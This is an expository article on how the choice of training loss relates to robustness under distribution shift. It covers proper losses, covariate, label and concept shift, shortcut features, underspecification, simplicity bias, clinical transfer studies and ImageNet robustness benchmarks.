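# How the training loss affects robustness to distribution shift

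## Training losses and kinds of distribution shift

In supervised machine learning, a predictor is a function f that takes an input x, such as a chest X-ray, and predicts a label y, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Training adjusts the function's numerical parameters until its predictions agree well with the known labels in the training data. People then use the predictor on new, unlabelled inputs, which may come from a different hospital, year or make of scanner. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data on which the model is used or tested. Accuracy often drops after a shift. The size of the drop depends on the data and the form of the model, and it may also depend on the loss, the formula that training minimizes.

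Changing the training loss usually takes only a line or two of code, so a loss that made models robust to distribution shift would be easy to adopt. Under some conditions, though, the choice of loss provably makes no difference.

### From one prediction to a training objective

A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) scores one prediction against one label, and lower is better. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss over the whole distribution of inputs and labels:

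R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Nobody can compute the risk exactly. In medicine that would require having seen every possible patient, as Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) point out in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*. The usual substitute is the average over the n training examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks, from a family of candidate functions, the one with the lowest average loss on the training examples, R̂. This average is a fair substitute for the expected loss in use if the training examples come from the distribution on which the predictor will be used. After a shift, R̂ still estimates the risk on the training distribution, and more data from the same source will not correct this.

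The loss function is one ingredient of the training objective, the whole quantity that training minimises. A common form is

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ‖θ‖²

Here θ denotes the parameters and wᵢ is the weight of example i. The last term is weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared parameters with strength λ. ERM is the case where every wᵢ is 1 and λ is 0.

Holland and Tanabe (2023), in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, distinguish the loss function from the criterion that combines many losses into one number. The criterion need not be the mean. Suppose that, under the same loss function, one model has a loss of 0.5 on each of ten examples, while another has a loss of 0 on nine of them and 4 on the tenth. ERM selects the second model because its average loss is only 0.4, but minimizing the worst loss on any example selects the first.

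### The standard losses

A classifier with K classes usually computes one raw score per class, the logit zₖ, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

qₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is −log q, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Berzal (2025) shows in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* that minimising it amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable.

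With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a single score s can replace the two logits. It is the logit for +1 minus the logit for −1, and the probability of +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The margin m = ys is the label y times the score. It is positive when the prediction is correct, and a larger margin means a higher probability for the correct label. Cross-entropy then becomes the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)).

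Squared error, (y − f(x))², is the standard loss for predicting quantities, but it can also be used for classification. It can be applied to the probability, giving (1 − q)², or to the raw score, giving (y − s)², which equals (1 − m)².

Take a model that outputs a score of 3, so that it gives the label +1 a probability of 0.953. The prediction may turn out right or confidently wrong:

| | True label +1 (margin 3) | True label −1 (margin −3) |
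|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the correct class | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.049 | 3.049 |
| Logistic loss | 0.049 | 3.049 |
| Squared error on the probability | 0.002 | 0.907 |
| Squared error on the score | 4 | 16 |

Cross-entropy has no upper bound. If the score of the wrong prediction rose from 3 to 6, its cross-entropy would rise to about 6.0, while squared error on the probability would rise only from 0.907 to 0.995. Squared error on the score is 4 even for a correct prediction with a margin of 3, because this loss is lowest at a margin of exactly 1 and increases beyond it.

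Two variants of cross-entropy come up often. Label smoothing, which *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced, replaces the hard targets (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest) with softer ones. In the notation of *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), a target tₖ becomes tₖ(1 − α) + α/K, and the loss is

−Σₖ [tₖ(1 − α) + α/K] log qₖ

With two classes and α = 0.1, the target for the correct class is 0.95. The loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.94 and rises beyond it. The model in the table has a margin slightly above this value.

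The focal loss came out of object detection, where easy background regions vastly outnumber objects and their many small losses make up most of the total. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) shrinks the loss of examples that the model already gets right:

−(1 − q)^γ log q

At γ = 0 this is plain cross-entropy. At γ = 2, the loss on the correct prediction in the table is about 1/445 of its cross-entropy, while the loss on the wrong one falls only from 3.05 to 2.77.

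A linear model has the score s = w·x + b, and training data are linearly separable if some w and b give every example a positive margin. Cross-entropy then has no minimum, because doubling such a w and b doubles every margin and lowers every loss. The weights can therefore grow without bound as the loss approaches zero, unless weight decay is used to stop them. A model interpolates its training data when it fits every example, which means every margin is positive in classification and every error is zero in regression.

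### Losses that recover the true probabilities

Inputs rarely settle the label completely. Suppose that at some input the label is +1 with true probability p, and that the model gives +1 the probability q. The expected cross-entropy there is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

If an outcome has true probability p and the model predicts q, the expected log loss has slope (q − p)/(q(1 − q)) in q, which is zero only at its minimum, q = p. The expected squared error has slope 2(q − p) and the same single minimum. A loss is strictly proper if only the true probabilities minimise its expected value, whatever those probabilities are.

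Absolute error is not proper. For a true probability p and a prediction q, its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is a straight line in q, so the minimum is at 0 or 1, and a 60% chance becomes a certainty. *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* (2018) classes the 0-1 loss, which counts mistakes, as proper but not strictly proper, because the true probability minimises it but so do other predictions. Losses on a raw score s can also recover p. The expected logistic loss is lowest at s = log(p/(1 − p)) and the expected squared error on the score at s = 2p − 1, and either value converts back to p. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) works out the general theory of such conversions.

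Neither label smoothing nor the focal loss is strictly proper. With K classes and smoothing weight α, label smoothing moves the optimal prediction from the true probability p to (1 − α)p + α/K, so with two classes and α = 0.1, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.86. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that the minimiser of the focal loss still ranks the right class first but gives distorted probabilities for every γ above 0. At γ = 2, a true probability of 0.9 becomes about 0.69. The paper also gives a formula for recovering the true probabilities from the distorted ones.

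### Kinds of distribution shift

A joint distribution of inputs and labels splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The usual names for shifts say which factor changes and which stays put.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, a dog-breed classifier might be trained on daytime photographs and used in the evening. The pictures are darker, but the relation between image and breed stays the same. Selecting the training data can have the same effect. Dockès and colleagues note that if researchers discard noisy CT scans before training, the mix of images changes but the relation between image and tumour volume does not.

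In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. The usual example is an epidemic. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, but more patients have it. Label shift therefore also changes p(y|x). Suppose 80% of patients with pneumonia cough, and 10% of other patients do. A patient who coughs has a 0.8% chance of pneumonia when prevalence is 0.1%, and a 30% chance when prevalence is 5%.

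In concept shift, p(y|x) changes. A rent of 900 euros for a given flat may count as expensive one year and as a bargain ten years later. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses the term only when p(x) stays fixed, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses it whenever the relation between features and labels changes. Concept shift often comes from an unrecorded variable. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that changes in p(x) are more common than changes in p(y|x) in computer vision, where human labellers agree from one set of images to the next, and that the reverse is true in tables of survey or business data, where variables are often missing. For example, if a table has no column for the local cost of living, the same age, job and schooling can go with different incomes in two regions.

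Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of groups within the data. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write the training distribution as a mixture Σ αᵍPᵍ over groups g and the test distribution as Σ βᵍPᵍ, with the same groups in different proportions. If the groups are the classes, this is label shift. Often each group combines a class with another attribute, such as cows on grass or cows on sand. If most cows in the training data stand on grass and most camels on sand, the background becomes a shortcut, a property that predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere.

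*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) argues that neither covariate shift nor label shift describes such cases. Covariate shift requires p(y|x) to stay fixed, and in the animal example that depends on how clear the pictures are. A sharp photograph of a cow shows a cow regardless of the backgrounds in other photographs, so its p(y|x) stays fixed. But p(y|x) can change for a picture of an animal on grass that is too blurred to identify. If the two species are equally common, and 90% of the cows but only 10% of the camels stand on grass, the animal is a cow with probability 0.9. If both species then come to stand on grass equally often, the probability falls to 0.5.

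### When the choice of loss cannot matter

Suppose only p(x) changes, the model can represent the true p(y|x), and unlimited training data cover every input that can occur at test time. Then every strictly proper loss leads to the same predictor, and no other predictor does better on the test data.

The risk is the average over inputs, weighted by p(x), of the expected loss at each input. With a strictly proper loss, the expected loss at each input is minimized only by predicting p(y|x), so a model that can represent p(y|x) can reach the minimum at every input at once. The weights p(x) determine how much each input contributes to the risk but don't change where its minimum lies, so it makes no difference whether an input supplied 1% or 99% of the training data. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) give the general theorem in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The same argument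 applies to logistic loss and squared error on the score, once the scores are converted back to probabilities.

A version of this survives with limited data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied models with a fixed number of parameters, one setting of which is exactly true. Past a certain sample size, they proved, plain maximum likelihood on the training data has an excess test loss of order

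Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training and test distributions, which measure how precisely data from each distribution determine the parameters. No other method, including training with a different loss, can improve the worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor. Without a shift, the trace equals the number of parameters. Consider a linear regression with two uncorrelated features that each have variance 1 in the test data. If one of them has a variance of only 0.01 in the training data, the trace rises from 2 to 101, so the shift makes the problem about fifty times harder.

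### Where the loss can matter

If p(y|x) changes, all strictly proper losses still lead to the old probabilities in the limit, so replacing one with another doesn't help. The loss can still affect how well predictions can be corrected afterward. Under label shift, people can correct them with Bayes' rule, by multiplying each class probability by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For example, suppose a model is trained on balanced classes and the test population has only 25% positives. If an input's true probability of being positive is 0.9 under the training distribution, its corrected probability is 0.75. The focal loss with γ = 2 produces 0.69 for the same input, which the correction lowers to 0.43, so the model predicts the wrong class.

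When a model is too limited to fit the true probabilities at every input, the loss and the training inputs together determine where it is wrong. Consider a model with one parameter w that predicts the probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). Suppose x is 1 or 3 equally often in training, and the true probability is 0.9 in both cases. No w fits both. Cross-entropy and squared error are both strictly proper losses, but they lead to different values of w. Training with cross-entropy gives w = 1.02, with predictions of 0.735 at x = 1 and 0.955 at x = 3. Training with squared error on the probability gives w = 2.14, with predictions of 0.895 and 0.998. The squared-error model is better if the test inputs are mostly 1s, and the cross-entropy model is better if they are mostly 3s.

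In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) prove the corresponding result for shifts in the inputs, covering a broad class of regression methods. A model too limited to represent the true function converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, which is generally not the best for the test inputs. Importance weighting aims to correct this by multiplying each example's loss by how much more common such inputs are in the test distribution than in the training distribution.

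Dockès and colleagues predicted smoking status from the records of 90,000 participants in the UK Biobank health study, and a flexible model beat a linear one with or without a shift in age. But a flexible model can still be unreliable in the extremes. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, forecast British wind speeds with three kinds of model, from simple formulas to generative neural networks, and none gave reliable probabilities for extreme winds. Adding a penalty on errors in the extremes helped, but made forecasts for ordinary days worse. The study involved no deliberate shift, but a place or season with more storms would shift the test data towards those extremes.

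Finite data raise a different problem, because the theorem of Ge and colleagues assumes that the training loss has a single minimum. They argue that large modern models come close to containing the truth because they are so expressive. This is plausible, but the same expressiveness lets many different parameter settings interpolate the training data, which conflicts with the assumption of a single minimum. When many models fit the data equally well, details of the loss and the training procedure can determine which one is learned. Waghmare and Ziegel make the general point that strictly proper losses share a minimum in the limit of infinite data but have different inductive biases in finite samples.

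Inputs that never occur in training are the extreme case. The theorem on strictly proper losses guarantees the right answer only where p(x) is above zero in the training distribution. If a heart-failure dataset contains only men, a predictor can output anything for women without changing its training risk. Suppose every training input has two features that always agree, (1, 1) with the label +1 and (−1, −1) with the label −1, and the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. All the margins equal w₁ + w₂, so cross-entropy, squared error and the focal loss depend only on that sum. The score for the new input (1, −1) is w₁ − w₂, which the sum does not determine. Inputs that are merely rare can also be missing from training. A combination that makes up 1% of the population is absent from a random sample of 100 examples 37% of the time.

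## Why a model that fits its training data can fail on other data

A model can reach the lowest possible training loss, do well on fresh data from the same source, and still fail after a distribution shift. Sometimes a rule that fails after the shift is the best one for the training data, so replacing one proper loss with another cannot help. In other cases, several rules fit the training data equally well, and which one the model learns depends on its form, its random initialization, or the order in which it learns features.

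### A shortcut that carries real information

Suppose a label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a model predicts it from two features that are also +1 or −1. A stable feature equals the label 75% of the time in every distribution. A shortcut feature equals the label 90% of the time in training but only 10% in testing. The two features are independent given the label.

Bayes' rule gives the best prediction for the training data. If s is the value of the stable feature and c the value of the shortcut, the log-odds of the label +1 (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of −1) are

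s ln(0.75/0.25) + c ln(0.9/0.1) = s ln 3 + c ln 9

Since ln 9 is twice ln 3, the sum always has the same sign as the shortcut. When both features are +1, the label is +1 with probability 27/28, or about 0.96. When the shortcut is +1 and the stable feature is −1, the probability is still 0.75.

| | Share of training data | Share of test data |
|---|---|---|
| Both features match the label | 67.5% | 7.5% |
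| Only the shortcut matches | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Only the stable feature matches | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| Neither matches | 2.5% | 22.5% |

The predictor that does best in training uses both features. It is right whenever the shortcut matches the label, which is 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing, and its average cross-entropy is 0.28 in training and 1.70 in testing. A predictor that used only the stable feature would be right 75% of the time on both, with an average cross-entropy of 0.56. Minimising the training loss favours the predictor that uses both features because its training loss is half as large.

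Squared error on the probability gives the same predictor as cross-entropy, because both are strictly proper and recover the true training probabilities, here 0.96 and 0.75. Label smoothing and the focal loss still rank the more probable class first, so accuracy stays at 10%. If the shortcut matched the label 90% of the time everywhere, the training data would look the same, and following the shortcut would be correct. Fixing the failure therefore requires other information, such as data from a second place where the shortcut is weaker, or an expert's knowledge that it is unreliable.

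Which feature the best predictor follows when the two disagree depends on how often each one matches the label. If the stable feature matched the label 95% of the time, its log-odds would be ln 19, and the best predictor would follow it instead of the shortcut. If the stable feature were always right, the best predictor would not need the shortcut, although training with cross-entropy can still produce a model that relies on one.

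*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that the photograph doesn't show, in which case the best predictor for the training data has to use the ink. But doctors who consult the network before reaching a diagnosis won't have drawn the marks yet.

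### Inputs outside the training data

Where there are no training examples, predictions depend on the form of the model. Suppose that y = x², that the training inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and that the model is a straight line. Least squares gives y = x − 1/6, which is never off by more than 0.17 in the training range. At x = 3, the line predicts 2.83, but the correct value is 9. A more flexible model, such as a polynomial of degree ten, can pass through all of ten training points and still take any value at x = 3.

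A model may fail on other data even when its equations have exactly the same form as the true relation. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a standard set of equations, then fitted the same equations to the early infection counts. The two unknowns were the transmission rate β and the average time D that a patient stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early counts determine this difference but not β or D individually.

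For example, if one illness stays infectious for ten days with β = 0.3 per day and another for two days with β = 0.7, cases of both at first double about every three and a half days. The ten-day illness peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the two-day illness with about 4.5%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of settings that fitted the early data identically but had peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the starting value of D, the infectious period, in the fitting procedure. Epidemiologists narrow the range with outside evidence on how long patients stay infectious and how often people meet.

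In image recognition, adding the missing inputs to the training data can remove the failure. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) compared people with three well-known networks on twelve kinds of image degradation, and people did better on nearly all of them. But networks trained directly on distorted images consistently beat people on the exact distortions used in training. This fix requires knowing in advance which distortions will occur.

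### Many models with the same test score

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These predictors can behave very differently after a shift. To check for such differences, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same model several times, changing only details such as the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples.

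They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, and ran its final training on ImageNet 30 times. The table gives each network's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, and the altered images are corrupted copies of ImageNet photographs.

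| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Between training runs, ResNet-50's accuracy on pixelated images varied more than twenty times as much as its accuracy on ordinary images. Picking the run with the best accuracy on ordinary images would hardly have helped, because that accuracy was only weakly related to accuracy on the corrupted images. Any two copies of the model classified 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs differently, and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

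Still, average accuracy on pixelated images is 56 points below ordinary accuracy, and a lucky seed recovers only a few of those points. The differences between seeds probably understate how much equally good models can vary, though, since changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of such models. The difference between ResNet-50 and BiT is much larger, but the two networks differ in size as well as in training data.

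The same thing happens in medical models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting point of the final training stage. The networks' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images could not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type.

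Linear models can have this problem too. The team built 1,000 versions of a linear model that predicts eye pressure from genes, each using different representatives of groups of closely correlated genetic variants. All the versions performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, but their performance on participants from other backgrounds varied far more. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

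How much a model relies on a shortcut can also depend on the random seed. Researchers used different seeds to produce 100 versions of the language model BERT for working out which person a pronoun refers to. Their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The researchers also measured how strongly each version associated occupations with women. The correlation between this and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

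Retraining a model several times can therefore help show why it fails after a shift. In the example with the 90% shortcut, every well-trained copy would make the same mistakes, because the training data favour a single rule. If copies with equal test scores disagree after a shift, the training data don't favour one over the others. A different loss could then change which model training produces, though not necessarily for the better.

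### Features that are easy to learn

When several models fit the training data equally well, the training method and the random seed both affect which one results. Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each using a small random batch of examples. Networks trained this way tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones. This is called simplicity bias, and it is a common explanation for why large networks generalise well.

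*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best possible use of it. One of the paper's artificial datasets has 50 features, each of which completely determines the label. A single threshold is enough for the first feature, because positive examples have values from 0.1 to 1 and negative examples have values from −1 to −0.1. For each of the other 49, positive and negative examples alternate across five separate intervals, so the boundary needs four pieces.

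A classifier that combined all 50 features would not change its predictions if one feature changed slightly. The trained networks used only the first feature, which was the easiest to learn. When Shah and colleagues shuffled that feature's values between examples, the networks' predictions became no better than chance. Shuffling the values of all the other features had no effect. With the easy feature removed, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the harder ones, so they were able to learn them.

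The pattern was the same for images. Each picture in another dataset showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks trained on these pictures used only the digits, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time when it trained on the photographs alone.

In these datasets the simple feature predicts the labels as well as the complex ones do, so nothing in the training data favors one over another. Shah and colleagues therefore also tested a simple feature that could predict only 95% of labels, while every complex feature still predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature, and their test accuracy was about 95%. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not fix this. A network that used a complex feature could have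 predicted every label, so these networks were less accurate than they could have been even without a distribution shift.

It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary data, because the researchers designed the datasets' features to differ sharply in simplicity. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that simplicity bias explains why networks rely so much on real shortcuts, if those shortcuts are usually simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such experiments depended on artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even when there is no obvious shortcut and each group has the same amount of data, because one group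 is harder for the model to learn.

### A proof for the XOR problem

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (June 2026) proved that a network can learn a shortcut first even when a perfect rule is available. An input consists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal. This rule, called exclusive-or (XOR), depends on the combination of the two numbers, because knowing only one of them leaves both labels equally likely. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label except in a fraction λ of cases. The remaining numbers are noise.

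The network has one layer of hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces negative results with zero. A second set of weights combines the units' outputs into a score. SGD trains both sets of weights together on the logistic loss, with fresh examples at every step. A failure therefore cannot be due to a shortage of data or to a network too limited to represent XOR.

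At first all the scores are close to zero, where the logistic loss is nearly linear in the margin. The shortcut correlates with the label by itself, so it gives each unit a steady push proportional to about 1/2 − λ. Very early in training, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight. The two then reinforce each other, and the weight on the shortcut grows exponentially. The weights for XOR can also grow exponentially, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of roughly √d. The shortcut alone soon determines the network's predictions on typical inputs.

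The margins are still small at that point, and the weight on the shortcut keeps growing exponentially until most examples have a large positive margin. The logistic loss is almost flat for such margins, so these examples then contribute little to further learning. After that, the weight on the shortcut grows only slowly, while the growth of the XOR weights shrinks exponentially as the margins increase. The exceptions still have a high loss, but there are too few of them to reverse this during the period the proof covers.

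That period is about as long as the same kind of network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. At the end of it, accuracy approaches 100% as d grows on examples where the shortcut is right, and 0% on the exceptions.

The theorem holds only if exceptions become rarer as the inputs get longer, with λ much smaller than 1/log d. It describes the network at one point in training and does not rule out that longer training would help. If λ stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar expect the shortcut to stop growing once the typical margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 0.1 this is ln 9, the log-odds of a shortcut that is right 90% of the time. Beyond this point, the exceptions outweigh the other examples and reduce the shortcut's weight.

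In simulations with enough exceptions, the network learned XOR and eventually classified both groups perfectly. Some units specialised in XOR and others kept the shortcut. The proof of why this happens covers only a simplified version with a single unit. In that version, reducing the exceptions from 10% to 1% makes XOR take more than four times as long to overtake the shortcut. There is still no proof for the whole network, deeper networks, repeated passes over the same data, inputs with values other than +1 and −1, or several competing shortcuts.

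The early part of the argument does not seem to depend much on the choice of loss. When the score is near zero, the logistic loss, squared error on the score and the hinge loss (which is 1 − m for margins m below 1 and zero above) all fall in proportion to the margin, so training should favour the same feature at first under each loss and differ mainly in speed. Shah and colleagues proved a similar result with the hinge loss, for a network that could use either a feature with one threshold or a feature with two. Later in training the choice of loss matters more, because the logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, while squared error on the score rises once the margin exceeds 1.

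### Failures in clinics and in image recognition

Outside such controlled settings, several causes of failure usually act at once. *Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children* (2026) developed models in Vietnam to predict which children with dengue would become severely ill, then tested them in Thailand. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random one who does not. AUROC was on average 11% lower in Thailand for dengue shock syndrome and 17% lower for a combined outcome.

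In Thailand, the AUROC for shock was 0.690 with a neural network, 0.679 with a method based on decision trees and 0.677 with logistic regression, so the type of model made little difference to how well patients were ranked. The patients clearly differed between the countries, because a classifier that guessed the country from a child's data had a concordance of 0.84, where 0.5 would be chance. These results do not show that the relation between symptoms and shock had changed, since AUROC can also fall when the patients in the new population are more alike and therefore harder to rank.

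The models also underestimated the risk overall, and their individual predictions were too extreme. The logistic regression model raised fewer false alarms about shock in Thailand than the World Health Organization's warning signs for dengue did (13% versus 47%), but it missed more cases (26% versus 6%).

A model applied to a new population can still rank cases well even when its probabilities are wrong. *Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use* applied a model developed on births in New York City to births in South Carolina and Florida. The model ranked patients about as well as before but systematically overestimated their risk. Changing only the intercept, which shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount, corrected the probabilities. Re-estimating the predictors' weights also improved the ranking, which suggests that some relations between predictors and outcome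 differed between the states.

In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) tested image recognition on objects that had the surface texture of other objects, so that shape and texture conflicted. When only the outline conveyed the shape, five leading networks named the object by its shape in 35% of trials and by its texture in 27%. People got the shape right in 87% of trials, but they had been told whether to judge by shape or by texture, and the networks had not. Baker and colleagues note that even the networks' two figures combined fall well short of the human result for shape. The networks named neither the shape nor the texture in more than a third of trials, although networks are often said to follow texture.

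A larger study in *iScience* in September 2026 tested more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories, including plain black silhouettes. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), none of the networks fully reproduced the human pattern of recognition, and all did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. Silhouettes are rare in ordinary photo collections, so the networks may have failed because the inputs were unfamiliar. They may also rely more on local detail that is easier to learn than overall shape.

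Researchers disagree about why convolutional networks prefer texture to shape. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the preference comes from their architecture, which builds up an image from small patches, and that more data will not remove it. If so, a new loss for the same architecture is unlikely to remove it either. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* shows that suitable training images can make networks much more resistant to particular distortions without a new architecture, but its experiments did not test whether the networks had come to rely on shape.

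## Measuring robustness with new and altered image test sets

ImageNet is a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers trained most image classifiers of the 2010s on its 1.3 million training images. From 2019 on, they built new test sets that keep some or all of the classes but change the pictures. Researchers can use these test sets to check whether a different loss makes a network more robust, but only if they account for accuracy on the original test set.

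### How researchers made the test sets

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2 from new Flickr photographs, following the original ImageNet collection procedure as closely as they could. Networks still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new set. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that people do about equally well on both sets.

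Crowd workers made ObjectNet by photographing household objects in their own homes, using viewpoints, rotations and backgrounds that the researchers prescribed. In the original evaluation, accuracy dropped by 40 to 45 points on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Some of the labels are doubtful, but a reanalysis that accounted for this still found a large drop.

ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 correctly classifies about 92% of ordinary photographs of these classes, but only 36% of the renditions. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of all 1,000 classes. Images in both sets lack much of the natural colour and texture of photographs, so networks that depend on colour and texture do worse on them.

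ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues selected them from labelled images they downloaded from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites. That network's accuracy on the set is therefore close to zero by construction. Taori and colleagues found that networks with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 were also near chance, which is 0.5% here. Above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A, so the photographs that one network misclassified were not necessarily hard for more accurate networks.

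ImageNet-C needs no new photographs. A program applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the ordinary test images at five levels of severity. The usual score is the mean corruption error. For a corruption c, let E(s, c) be a model's error rate at severity s. The corruption error compares it with that of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE(c) = 100 × Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

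A model's corruption error for one type of corruption, CE(c), is its error rate as a percentage of AlexNet's. If a model gets 60% of blurred images wrong and AlexNet gets 80% wrong, the model's corruption error for blur is 75. The mean corruption error is the average of CE(c) over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better.

A network can score better on corrupted images even if corruption lowers its accuracy just as much. Taori and colleagues averaged accuracy over 38 corruptions and got 21.6% for AlexNet and 41.6% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is also about 20 points more accurate on clean images, so both networks lose about 35 points.

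By 2022, some models were nearly as accurate on naturally shifted images as on ImageNet. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) calculated the share of ImageNet accuracy each model kept on natural shifts, which included sketches and other renditions. ALIGN kept 98% and BASIC 97%, and both were trained on more than a billion captioned images. On artificial corruptions and stylised images, the best model tested kept 82%. ALIGN and BASIC could not be tested on these images because they were private, and nobody had reported their results.

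High scores on renditions are hard to interpret when the training data come from the web. ImageNet's makers collected photographs, so a sketch is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that web-scale collections cover so many styles that they may already include those in the test sets.

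### Effective and relative robustness

If one network has 90% accuracy on ordinary images and 76% on shifted ones, and another has 80% and 75%, the first is more accurate on the shifted images. But its accuracy drops by 14 points, while the second network's drops by only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore compare a model's accuracy on shifted images with the accuracy expected from its score on ordinary images.

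They compute the prediction from standard models, which trained only on ImageNet and without any technique meant to increase robustness. For each model, they convert the accuracy x on the ordinary test set and the accuracy on the shifted set into log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). They then fit a straight line with slope a and intercept b through the converted values. Converting the line back into accuracies gives the baseline β:

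ln(β(x)/(1 − β(x))) = a ln(x/(1 − x)) + b

The effective robustness of a model f is the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy on the shifted set:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the ordinary accuracy and acc₂ the shifted accuracy.

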